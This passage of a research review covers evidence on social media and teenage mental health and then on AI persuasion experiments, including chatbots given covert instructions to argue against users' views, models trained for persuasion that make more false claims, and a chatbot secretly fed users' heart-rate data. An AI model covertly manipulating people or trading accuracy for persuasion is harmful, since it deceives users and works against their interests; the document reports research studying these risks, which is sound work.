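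Much of the disagreement is about what to measure. Orben and Przybylski's main analysis covered boys and girls, many kinds of screen use and a broad measure of wellbeing that included whether a child shared toys. A team including Haidt reanalysed the same data, looking only at social media and at symptoms such as anxiety and low mood. They found a typical association of about −0.20 for girls, or roughly 4% of the variation, and −0.04 for boys. Similarly, a review of 226 studies found that social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with overall wellbeing, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety.

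Haidt and Rausch are right that the narrower measures are closer to the question, since data on boys' gaming don't help show whether Instagram makes girls depressed. Narrowing an analysis after seeing the broad result is somewhat risky, because researchers can usually find a subgroup with a larger effect, but Haidt and Rausch's theory was about girls and depression. The narrower correlations are still small, but they are compatible with a doubled risk of depression among heavy users, who are a minority and mostly not depressed.

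None of this shows whether social media use or mental health problems came first. Candice Odgers, a psychologist and prominent critic of Haidt, argues that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. Haidt and Rausch reply with studies that followed the same adolescents over time. In one study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted more symptoms later. In another, increases in use predicted later depression, and a separate analysis of the same dataset found that earlier symptoms did not predict later use. But some studies find that use and symptoms each predict the other, and a 2025 study that Haidt and Rausch acknowledge found that use did not predict later symptoms in either sex.

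Even if a teenager's phone use comes before her depression, it may not be the cause. Suppose a girl's friends drop her in September, she spends October on her phone, and she is depressed by December. Losing her friends may have caused both the phone use and the depression.

### What happens when people stop

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning some people to cut back. Haidt and Rausch favour a review of 32 such trials with 5,544 participants, in which restricting social media reduced depression by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson reviewed 27 studies and found an average benefit of 0.088, which was not statistically significant.

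Haidt and Rausch object that Ferguson combined trials of very different lengths. Other researchers reanalysed his data and found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse by 0.175 standard deviations, while longer ones made them feel better by 0.156. Withdrawal could explain this pattern, since a person who misses her apps may be irritable for a few days. But the trials were split by length after Ferguson had published his results, and the pattern would be more persuasive if new trials designed to test it found it again.

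The largest experiment found smaller effects. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues worked with Meta as part of the research project on the 2020 election. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election, and offered the rest $25 to deactivate for only the first of those weeks. Afterwards, everyone reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious.

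Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Averaged across both platforms and all three feelings, the change is equivalent to about 4 in 100 people moving one step on the five-step scale, for example from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often".

Whether the Instagram result is statistically significant depends on how many tests one counts. If Instagram had no effect, a result at least this large would occur by chance 1.6% of the time, which is below the usual threshold of 5%. But the researchers had registered 61 outcomes, most of them political. After their planned correction for multiple tests, the figure was 0.139 for Instagram, above their threshold of 0.05, and 0.002 for Facebook. A reader interested only in Instagram and mood could reasonably use the uncorrected figure. Either way, the best estimate of the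 effect is 0.041, which is very small.

Allcott and colleagues also found that people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, including TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube. People who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of the time they saved on other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compares using Instagram and Facebook with using other apps, and spending less time on social media altogether could have a larger effect.

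Participants' expectations may have inflated the results of the smaller trials. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having the control group deactivate briefly too. Small trials that find nothing are also less likely to get published. But some small trials studied people with more to gain. In one, 220 distressed young people aged 17 to 25 either cut down to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as usual. Those who cut down reported less depression, less anxiety and better sleep.

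### Project Mercury

Meta also ran an experiment in 2020, code-named Project Mercury, which became public through court filings in November 2025. It worked with the measurement company Nielsen to ask a random group of users to deactivate Facebook for a week. According to Meta's summary, which Haidt and Rausch quote, these users reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then called off further work and internally dismissed the findings as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee reportedly warned that hiding the findings would resemble what tobacco companies did with their research on cigarettes.

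Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, told Reuters that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and had made real changes over the years to protect teenagers. The objection about expectations has some merit, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them may well report feeling better without it. But this problem affects nearly every experiment of this kind, and it was a reason to design a better study rather than to stop. Without published effect sizes, Project Mercury adds little to what is known about how much Facebook affects mood, and is more important as evidence of what Meta knew and chose not to publish.

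### When Facebook came to campus

When one student quits social media, her friends stay online, so some researchers have instead studied what happens when a whole community joins. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin combined the dates it reached each college with a long-running survey of students' health. They compared changes in students' mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet.

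Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, which the economists put at roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The comparison accounts for permanent differences between colleges and for national trends. It could still mislead if students at the colleges that got Facebook early were already becoming unhappier for some other reason. The evidence suggested that Facebook probably worsened mental health by leading students to compare themselves unfavourably with others.

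Several other natural experiments use the arrival of fast internet. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that found worse mental health afterwards, particularly among young women and girls. Fast internet also brings games, streaming, pornography and new jobs, so these studies are less informative about social media. One American study of 2000 to 2008 found that broadband improved wellbeing and reduced suicides, and attributed both effects to a stronger local economy.

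### How a tiny average can hide serious harm

Suppose 1,000 girls join an app and their mental health falls by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. Every girl might feel very slightly worse. Or 950 might be unaffected while 50 get worse by a full standard deviation, enough to move a girl from the middle of her year group to below about 84% of it. Or 100 might get worse by a full standard deviation while the other 900 improve by about 0.056 standard deviations each, because they like keeping up with their friends. A trial's average result doesn't show which of these happened, but a parent or regulator would respond to each very differently.

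A small average effect could conceal a badly harmed minority, which is a good reason not to dismiss small averages, but it isn't evidence that such a minority exists. The same reasoning would apply to any harmless activity, and it could equally suggest a hidden minority whom the app greatly helps. If a small average could always be explained as concealing serious harm, no result could count against the claim. The claim therefore needs evidence that identifies the harmed minority.

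One way is to check whether scores become more spread out. In the case with 50 badly affected girls, the spread would grow by only about 2% if the girls' starting scores came from all parts of the range, so a trial with a few hundred participants would probably miss it. A better way is to name a vulnerable group in advance and recruit enough of its members.

Allcott and colleagues found that the benefit of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, and less than half as large in every other group. That fits the theory that Instagram is especially bad for young women, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers had not planned this comparison and the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The benefit of leaving Facebook was larger for people over 35. People who started out unhappier, or who used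 the platforms more, did not gain significantly more than others, which does not fit well with a simple theory that the platforms mainly harm vulnerable, heavy users.

In an international survey of 15-year-olds, Helliwell and colleagues report that teenagers who use social media for seven or more hours a day are more likely than light users to give their lives the highest possible rating, but also more likely to give a very low one. Teenagers who never use social media show the same pattern, so the extreme ratings may reflect who these teenagers are, rather than heavy use being good for some and bad for others. The internal Meta study of teenagers who felt bad about their bodies has a similar problem.

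Small average effects can also matter when no hidden minority is harmed much more than everyone else, if enough people experience them. The Happier Lives Institute, which studies how to improve wellbeing, makes this argument about an average effect of 0.09 standard deviations, according to WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report*. Haidt and Rausch calculate that if cutting back improved everyone's wellbeing by 0.22 standard deviations, the share of young adults below a common cut-off for probable depression would fall by about a third, from roughly 7.7% to 5.0% on the scale they use. An improvement of 0.060, which the largest experiment found for Facebook, would reduce the share to about 6.8%, a fall of roughly a tenth. Both calculations assume that everyone improves by the same amount and that the gains last, and neither assumption has much support.

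### Did social media cause the rise in distress?

Haidt and Rausch argue that harm on this scale must show up in national statistics, and that the timing fits. Between 2015 and 2018, 15-year-olds' life satisfaction fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories and rose significantly in only one. Loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries between 2012 and 2018.

Trends over a longer period and in more countries look different. Helliwell and colleagues, who edit the World Happiness Report, compared young people's ratings of their lives in 2006–2010 with recent ones. In eight of ten world regions, with about 90% of the world's population, the ratings had improved, either outright or relative to those of people over 25. They had fallen on both counts only in Western Europe and in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, counted as one region. Young people in Latin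 America use social media heavily and are relatively happy.

These trends are a serious problem for the view that social media makes teenagers miserable wherever it arrives, but less of a problem for the claim about Western countries. Rising incomes could mask the harm in some places, and close families might protect teenagers in others. These explanations need to be tested, because otherwise any country's trend would fit the theory. Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries. Their international data offer limited support for this, since differences in how teenagers use social media, and in how strongly use is linked to unhappiness, don't account for the large falls. A sense of belonging at school was also a stronger predictor of life satisfaction than social media use, by a factor of four among girls in Britain and Ireland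 and six across all 47 countries in the survey.

The deactivation results are too small to explain the whole rise in distress, but they may not be a fair test. Distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations between 2008 and 2022, and leaving Instagram improved mood in that age group by about 17% of that amount. Allcott and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean Instagram caused 17% of the rise, because five extra weeks away from one app is very different from a generation growing up with it. Haidt and Rausch add that when teenagers moved their social lives online, even those without accounts lost time with friends in person. An experiment on individuals would miss that loss. The study of Facebook's arrival would capture some of it and found a larger effect, though the two studies measured mental health differently.

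Social media is therefore a plausible contributor to the rise in some Western countries, but nobody has a good estimate of how much it contributed. Other candidates include economic conditions, worry about the climate and greater willingness to diagnose mental illness.

Official reports haven't resolved the dispute. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compares three prominent American reports from 2023 and 2024, by the Surgeon General's office, the National Academies of Sciences and the American Psychological Association. The Surgeon General's office called for policies that further limit children's access to social media. The National Academies found that the evidence didn't support causal conclusions about the whole population, and advised against strict age limits. The three reports cited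 similar types of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped.

Some of this is unsurprising, because in a field with thousands of studies, three committees could easily pick different examples of the same finding. But if each had looked for the strongest evidence, they should have agreed on more of it. Their limited agreement is a good reason not to treat any one of these reports as the scientific consensus. It doesn't show which of them was right, and it isn't evidence that social media is safe.

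### How much of this is the algorithm?

Very little of this research isolates the effect of the feed algorithm. The study of Facebook's arrival is the clearest example. Facebook had no news feed in 2004 and 2005, so the harm to those students didn't come from an algorithm choosing posts to hold their attention. Seeing profiles and photographs, and knowing that others were at parties without them, may have been enough.

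The restriction experiments remove messages from friends, strangers' comments and the feed all at once, so they can't isolate the feed's effect. The broadband studies are even less specific. Sextortion depends on strangers being able to contact children, which a company could prevent without changing its ranking formula. In Latin American data, Helliwell and colleagues report that heavy use of platforms built around algorithmic feeds was more negatively linked to happiness than heavy use of platforms built for keeping in touch. This would be expected if the algorithm does harm, but people who choose to spend five hours on TikTok may differ from those who spend five hours on WhatsApp.

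The experiment that moved hostile political posts on X changed only the ranking, but its effects on anger and sadness didn't last, and the participants were adults. No experiment seems to have compared how a personalised feed and an otherwise identical feed in chronological order affect teenagers' mental health.

### The missing under-16s

A 2026 review of 40 randomised experiments on restricting social media found none with participants under 16, although most of the public argument is about younger teenagers. Haidt and Rausch cite evidence that the link between social media use and poor mental health is strongest at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. If so, experiments on college students could greatly underestimate the harm to younger teenagers. They might also overestimate it, for example if younger teenagers' parents already limit what they do online. A review for the British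 government's science department, DSIT (2026), also found a lack of high-quality causal evidence on children.

The same department commissioned a pilot in which families tried restricting social media during May 2026. Savanta's *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes interviews with 309 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents before and after the pilot. Some limited each app to 15 minutes a day, some blocked social media from 9pm to 7am, some deleted the apps, and a control group changed nothing. WhatsApp and YouTube stayed available to everyone.

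Many teenagers reported better sleep, mood and concentration. Families found the night-time curfew easiest to keep, and it improved sleep most consistently. Deleting the apps helped with concentration but cut teenagers off from group chats where their friends made plans. Some felt isolated, partly because nobody else at school was under the same rules. Teenagers in every group got round the limits by using laptops and old phones.

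The British government said the pilot's results supported its plan to ban social media for under-16s, according to MLex's *Teens less stressed, focus more in school when off social media* (2026). That claim goes well beyond what the pilot could show. Savanta grouped families by their preferences, some families then switched to a different restriction, and the results rely on what people said in interviews. The pilot's report warns that it could not establish cause and effect. Alan Woodward, a computer security professor quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new policies announced on social media curfews*, called it a feasibility study. He wrongly said it had no control group, but he was right that families who volunteer for such a trial are especially keen to cut back, and that people tend to say yes when asked whether something helped. The pilot is useful for choosing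 which restrictions to test properly.

A randomised trial of limiting adolescents' social media use is under way in Bradford, in the north of England. According to Bradford Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust's *The IRL Trial* (2026), the researchers aim to recruit 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 schools. They will assign whole year groups at random, so that pupils who have to cut back will do so alongside their classmates. For six weeks, an app will limit half of the year groups to an hour of social media a day and block it from 9pm to 7am. The other half will have the same app, but it will only record their use. The main outcome is anxiety, which pupils will report in a questionnaire. The trial is due to finish on 31 May 2027.

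This design addresses two weaknesses of earlier experiments, the participants' age and the isolation of quitting alone. Pupils will still know whether their app is restricting them, so their expectations could influence their answers. The trial assigns only 30 to 36 year groups, and pupils in the same year tend to resemble one another, so its results will be less precise than if its 4,500 pupils were assigned individually. Six weeks is also too short to reveal the effects of using social media from age 11 to 16.

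Britain's planned restrictions will allow longer studies. The research charity Wellcome is spending £9.3 million on ten of them, which should involve more than 300,000 young people, according to EconoTimes' *Wellcome Funds 10 Projects to Assess UK Social Media Limits for Children* (2026). Manchester Metropolitan University's *Impact of under-16 social media restrictions on children’s mental health* (2026) announces a study that will use two decades of data, which should make it easier to distinguish any effect of the restrictions from existing trends.

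## Does knowing the individual make AI more persuasive?

A feed can only select from other people's posts, but a chatbot can write a new argument for each person. How worrying that is depends on how persuasive AI is and, separately, on how much more persuasive personal data makes it. Suppose a chatbot's standard argument for a new tax raises people's support by 8 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and an argument tailored to each person raises it by 8.5. A journalist could truthfully report that personalised AI moved opinion by 8.5 points, although the personal data added only half a point.

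AI is very persuasive in conversations that researchers pay people to have. Giving the AI personal data about those people has usually made it little more persuasive, but most experiments have used only basic facts such as age and political party.

### Ads matched to personality

Matching messages to personality is older than chatbots. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three experiments with Facebook ads that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers estimated from people's online behaviour how extraverted or how open to new experiences they were, and wrote versions of each ad to suit different personalities. Matching ads drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that didn't match or weren't personalised.

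These gains are relative to a small base. If 10 in every 100,000 people who see an ordinary ad buy the product, a 50% gain means 15 do. The increase is useful to a shop, but almost everyone still ignores the ad. Matz and colleagues also warned that the method could "covertly exploit weaknesses" in people's character.

Alexander Nix, chief executive of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, had already claimed that his company could change votes by exploiting voters' psychological vulnerabilities (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024, *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*). The company worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and closed in 2018 after several countries began investigations. A British parliamentary committee condemned its kind of targeting as a threat to democracy. But Nix's claims about his own company's product are poor evidence that it worked, and a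 company can misuse millions of people's data without changing many votes.

The Facebook experiments were better evidence, but Dean Eckles and colleagues pointed out that Facebook had not shown the ads to randomly assigned audiences. Its delivery system shows each ad to the people it predicts will respond. In an invented example, keen shoppers in an audience of introverts click on 3% of beauty ads and the rest click on 1%, whatever the wording. If Facebook shows a quiet ad to a group that is 80% keen shoppers and a loud ad to one that is 20% keen shoppers, the click rates are 2.6% for the quiet ad and 1.4% for the loud one. The quiet ad looks much better suited to introverts, although the wording made no difference.

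In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and her co-authors agreed that such algorithms could threaten field studies, but argued that they were very unlikely to explain these results. Facebook's system would have had to favour the matching ad in each group by coincidence. Still, random assignment would have ruled this out, and ad platforms don't make that easy. According to *The A-B Test Deception*, even the testing tools that platforms offer advertisers can deliver each ad to a different mix of users. Most AI experiments avoid the problem because the researchers themselves randomly assign what each participant sees.

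### GPT-4 with six facts about its opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for personalised AI persuasion. In the study, 900 people each spent about ten minutes debating a social or political question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of the human and AI opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

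When GPT-4 had the six facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81% higher than in a debate between two people without such facts. This figure combines the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the facts. Without the facts, the odds with GPT-4 were 22% higher than with a human opponent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, mistakenly treat the 81% as the effect of personalisation alone when planning the size of their own experiment.

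The effect of personalisation is the difference between the two versions of GPT-4. The odds were about 48% higher with the facts (1.81 divided by 1.22). That would be a large effect, but only 150 people debated each version and the result was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04), so the true effect could be much smaller. Human opponents who received the same facts did no better than those who didn't.

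The format may also have favoured personalisation. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it had little room for evidence and had to choose its points carefully. The computer also assigned each participant a side to argue, and participants' opinions tended to move towards that side in every condition except personalised GPT-4. The experiment may therefore partly measure how well GPT-4 stopped people from persuading themselves of the side they were arguing.

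### Tailored messages that did no better

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a larger test with 8,587 Americans. GPT-4 wrote each participant a message of about 200 words on one of four issues, such as sanctions on China. One group read a general message. Another read a message tailored using one to nine facts about the reader, such as religion, occupation and party. A third group read messages tailored using false facts, so a young Democrat might read a message written for an elderly Republican.

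The general messages moved opinion by 6.20 points on average and the correctly tailored ones by 4.83, but this difference could be due to chance. Messages tailored to the wrong person moved it by 3.12 points. GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive when it had more facts about people. On sanctions against China, tailoring made the messages clearly less persuasive. The tailored messages moved opinion by 7.29 points and the general ones by 11.94.

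Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments on these issues may work well on nearly everyone, or that GPT-4 may lack information about what different groups believe. Its messages may also rely on stereotypes. One written for "a religious woman of 60 from Texas" could easily annoy someone who fits that description.

The psychologists Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz cautioned against concluding from this that AI can't personalise well. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed and said they expected other experiments to find an advantage for tailoring. Judging by the P-value they report, their own results don't rule out a small advantage of nearly a point.

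### Almost 77,000 conversations later

The largest experiments found a gain of about that size or smaller. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. The first gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, in the participant's own words. The second trained the model on past conversations labelled with people's opinions and nine facts about each person. The third used a separate model, trained on the same kind of information, to choose the reply most likely to persuade the participant.

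On average, personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. The sample was large enough to show that the gain was real, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Other changes did much more:

| Change | Average gain in persuasion |
| --- | --- |
| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 points |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 points |
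| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence, and not just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Choosing replies that a model predicts will persuade (open-source models) | 2.3 points |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 points |

Choosing replies in this way added only about 0.6 points to the effect of commercial models such as GPT-4.5, not much more than personalisation did. Perhaps their replies varied too little for the choice to matter. But the method raised a small open-source model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A campaign with a modest budget could therefore gain more from persuasion training than from buying a database of voters.

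The comparison may understate the value of adapting to a person, because even an unpersonalised chatbot learns about her during the conversation. If she says she opposes a tax because her brother runs a shop, the chatbot can talk about small shops in its next reply. The 0.43 points measure only the gain from giving a model information in advance or training the model on it. Adapting during the conversation could explain some of the advantage of conversation over a written message, but the experiment can't show how much, because the conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained much more material than a 200-word message.

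### Facts, whether or not they are true

Telling the AI to provide information made it more persuasive than any other instruction in these experiments. Telling it to use storytelling or appeal to the participant's moral values worked less well than a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

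Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that where training and prompting made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. A plausible reason is that a model told to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones. A system scored only on how far it shifts opinions is also not penalised for making false claims that persuade people.

Newer experiments suggest that listeners don't correct for this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), false claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to suspect that their partner had lied. Since falsehoods aren't especially persuasive, a company could in principle train a model to be both persuasive and accurate. Some models in these experiments were more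 accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

### Against expert human persuaders

The same 2026 experiments show how much more persuasive AI has become. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found AI and people about equally persuasive. But most of those studies used GPT-3 or GPT-4, and few of the people they compared with AI were experts.

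In experiments covering 18,978 text conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues matched newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much stronger human competition. On British policy questions, AI moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public, 5.6 further than the winners of a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 further than professional canvassers. It also beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves, researched them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have said in their place, reduced the gap but didn't close it.

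The AI's advantage seems to come from how quickly and how much it writes, rather than from special insight into the person. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. Human persuaders who relied on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts.

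AI also changed what people did. In another experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p.

Most of these effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. More than four months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving. It is still remarkable that a single conversation had any effect months later, but anyone who wanted to keep people persuaded would have to talk to them again.

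### Why the experiments disagree

The positive results on personalisation mostly come from settings where the unpersonalised argument was weak or short. In the GPT-4 debates, the AI could write only a sentence or two at a time. A chatbot that can make 25 factual claims is likely to mention something the listener cares about without knowing anything about her, so a profile has less to add. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in advertising. When an AI and human experts both wrote ads to suit open or neurotic personalities, they did about equally well, and people chose the AI's ads 51.1% of the time. The AI had a larger advantage when both used general appeals, such as citing an authority, and people chose its ads 59.1% of the time. But the experiment compared AI with human experts, so it doesn't show whether ads work better when they match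 the reader's personality.

The kind of personal data may matter too. Knowing that a man is 45 and votes Republican is little help in predicting which argument for a carbon tax would move him, but knowing his psychological traits might help more. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had ChatGPT write messages to fit people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, these messages were more influential than unpersonalised ones. However, some of the measures were people's own ratings of how persuasive a message was, which may not match how far it changes their minds. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) measured changes in political attitudes and found no clear advantage for customised messages over a good generic one.

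Months of conversation would give a chatbot much more information than any of these profiles. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, came closer to this situation. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, one that had a summary of a long questionnaire about them, or one that had no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. The chatbots weren't trying to change anyone's mind, so the study can't show whether a long memory makes them more persuasive.

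The effect of personalisation probably also depends on what researchers are trying to change. The Facebook experiments measured clicks and purchases, while most AI experiments measure political opinions. Someone may buy a lipstick on impulse because the ad seems to be about her, but want evidence before changing her mind about sanctions on China. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on actions. A small gain from personalisation in political debates is therefore weak evidence that personalisation adds little to selling.

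### Reading a person's body

A system could also respond to how a person feels at that moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 people in virtual-reality headsets. GPT-4 Turbo argued against their opinions on everyday subjects such as social media and the cost of living. In some conversations, the headset secretly sent data on the person's heart rate and pupil size to the model, which had instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

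Participants who didn't know about the sensing rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had these data, compared with 2.33 when it didn't. Across the whole study, 53% of conversations with sensing moved people towards the chatbot's position, compared with 26% of those without it.

These large differences may have little to do with heart rates. When Wei and colleagues turned the sensing off, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. With sensing on, the chatbot asked fewer questions and made more statements, which might be more persuasive regardless of the listener's heart rate. A better control would give the model the same instructions with another person's heart rate, much as Hackenburg and Margetts gave GPT-4 false facts about participants. The size of the effect is also very uncertain because the study had only 24 participants.

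Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing, and its advantage in the ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. People may have become suspicious, or they may have been getting tired, since the conversations after the disclosure always came last. Disclosure doesn't reliably protect people. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) tested pop-up warnings on political ads that closely matched the reader's personality, and the matching ads kept their advantage.

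### Eight weeks of covert argument

Nearly all of these experiments paid people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use. They built an assistant like ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

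Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. Expressed as a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effect was 1 percentage point for the covert argument and 21 for the open conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert argument may have had no effect on this measure.

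Part of the reason is that the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Of the people assigned to it, 40% never saw the argument. Among those who did, the estimated effect doubles to 0.068 standard deviations.

The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect also had more time to wear off, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the argument was 0.14 standard deviations. That comparison is less reliable because the researchers didn't choose at random who had a recent opening. If it is roughly right, a recent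 covert argument has about two-fifths the effect of a full open one.

Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue openly to have a large effect, which would make it easier to catch. Participants with the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, though they used it just as much during the eight weeks. But the researchers chose restrained instructions and did no special persuasion training, so a determined company might have a larger effect. On the other hand, they picked a subject on which few Americans have firm views, so covert argument would probably do less to change votes in a presidential election.

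The result applies less well to a chatbot that is selling something. Few people bring up basic income with an assistant, and only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. But people often talk to chatbots about money, health, work and relationships, so a company trying to sell loans, supplements or a more expensive subscription would have far more opportunities than one trying to change opinions about basic income.

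### The fear that researchers have hardly tested

The covert chatbot had access to each participant's opinion, but it didn't look for moments when the person was lonely, ashamed or short of money. Hardly any experiments have tested an AI that does. No published study seems to have had an AI infer such a vulnerability and use it to persuade people against their interests. The main obstacle is ethical, since researchers can't justify pushing expensive loans on people in debt to find out whether it works. Wei and colleagues came closest by using signs of a person's temporary state, but they deliberately avoided personal decisions about health, money and safety.

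The main fear about personalised persuasion is therefore largely untested, and the small gains from knowing someone's age or party are a poor guide to it. Those facts help a chatbot choose an argument, but a vulnerable person may act on a bad argument or on none at all. A man who has just lost his job may agree to a loan he would have refused a month earlier. A lender that knew when he lost his job could send everyone the same message and time his to arrive that week.

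There are also reasons to expect personalisation to add less. Systems still make large errors when they estimate states such as loneliness from phone data, and a clumsy attempt to exploit someone's sadness could put them off. A message that frightens or flatters everyone might also work nearly as well as one aimed at a particular weakness, as general arguments did in the political experiments.

Researchers could test part of this without harming anyone by persuading people to do something they already want to do. For example, they could recruit people who want to go to bed earlier and have an app estimate when each person is having a bad evening. Half would get a reminder to put the phone away on those evenings, and the other half would get the same reminder on random evenings. If the first group went to bed earlier after its reminders than the second group did, knowing a person's state would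 have made the message more persuasive.

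## What does testing many versions of a message add?

In most experiments on personalised persuasion, a language model used facts such as a person's age or political party to predict which argument would suit them. Testing many versions instead measures which messages work, so a company can keep those without knowing why they work.

### From one winner for everyone to one for each person

Consider an app that reminds people to put their phones away at night and asks them to reply "done". It has two wordings. One says that sleep doctors recommend stopping by eleven, and the other says that most users have already stopped. Half of the users are under 40, and the reply rates are invented:

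| | Doctors' wording | Other users' wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 26% | 36% |
| 40 or over | 42% | 24% |
| Everyone | 34% | 30% |

After an A/B test, the app sends the doctors' wording to everyone and gets replies to 34% of its reminders.

A model of differing effects uses the results of the same test to predict which wording will do better with each type of user. In this case age is enough to predict this, and sending each age group the wording that works best for it raises the reply rate to 39%. The model has to predict how much the wording changes a user's chance of replying, not just who replies, because some conscientious users answer every reminder whatever its wording.

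Age is no help with a 60-year-old who distrusts doctors. She replies to 30% of reminders with the doctors' wording and 50% of the others. A bandit algorithm can discover this by changing what it sends as she responds. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, describe a simple one, which would work like this in the sleep app:

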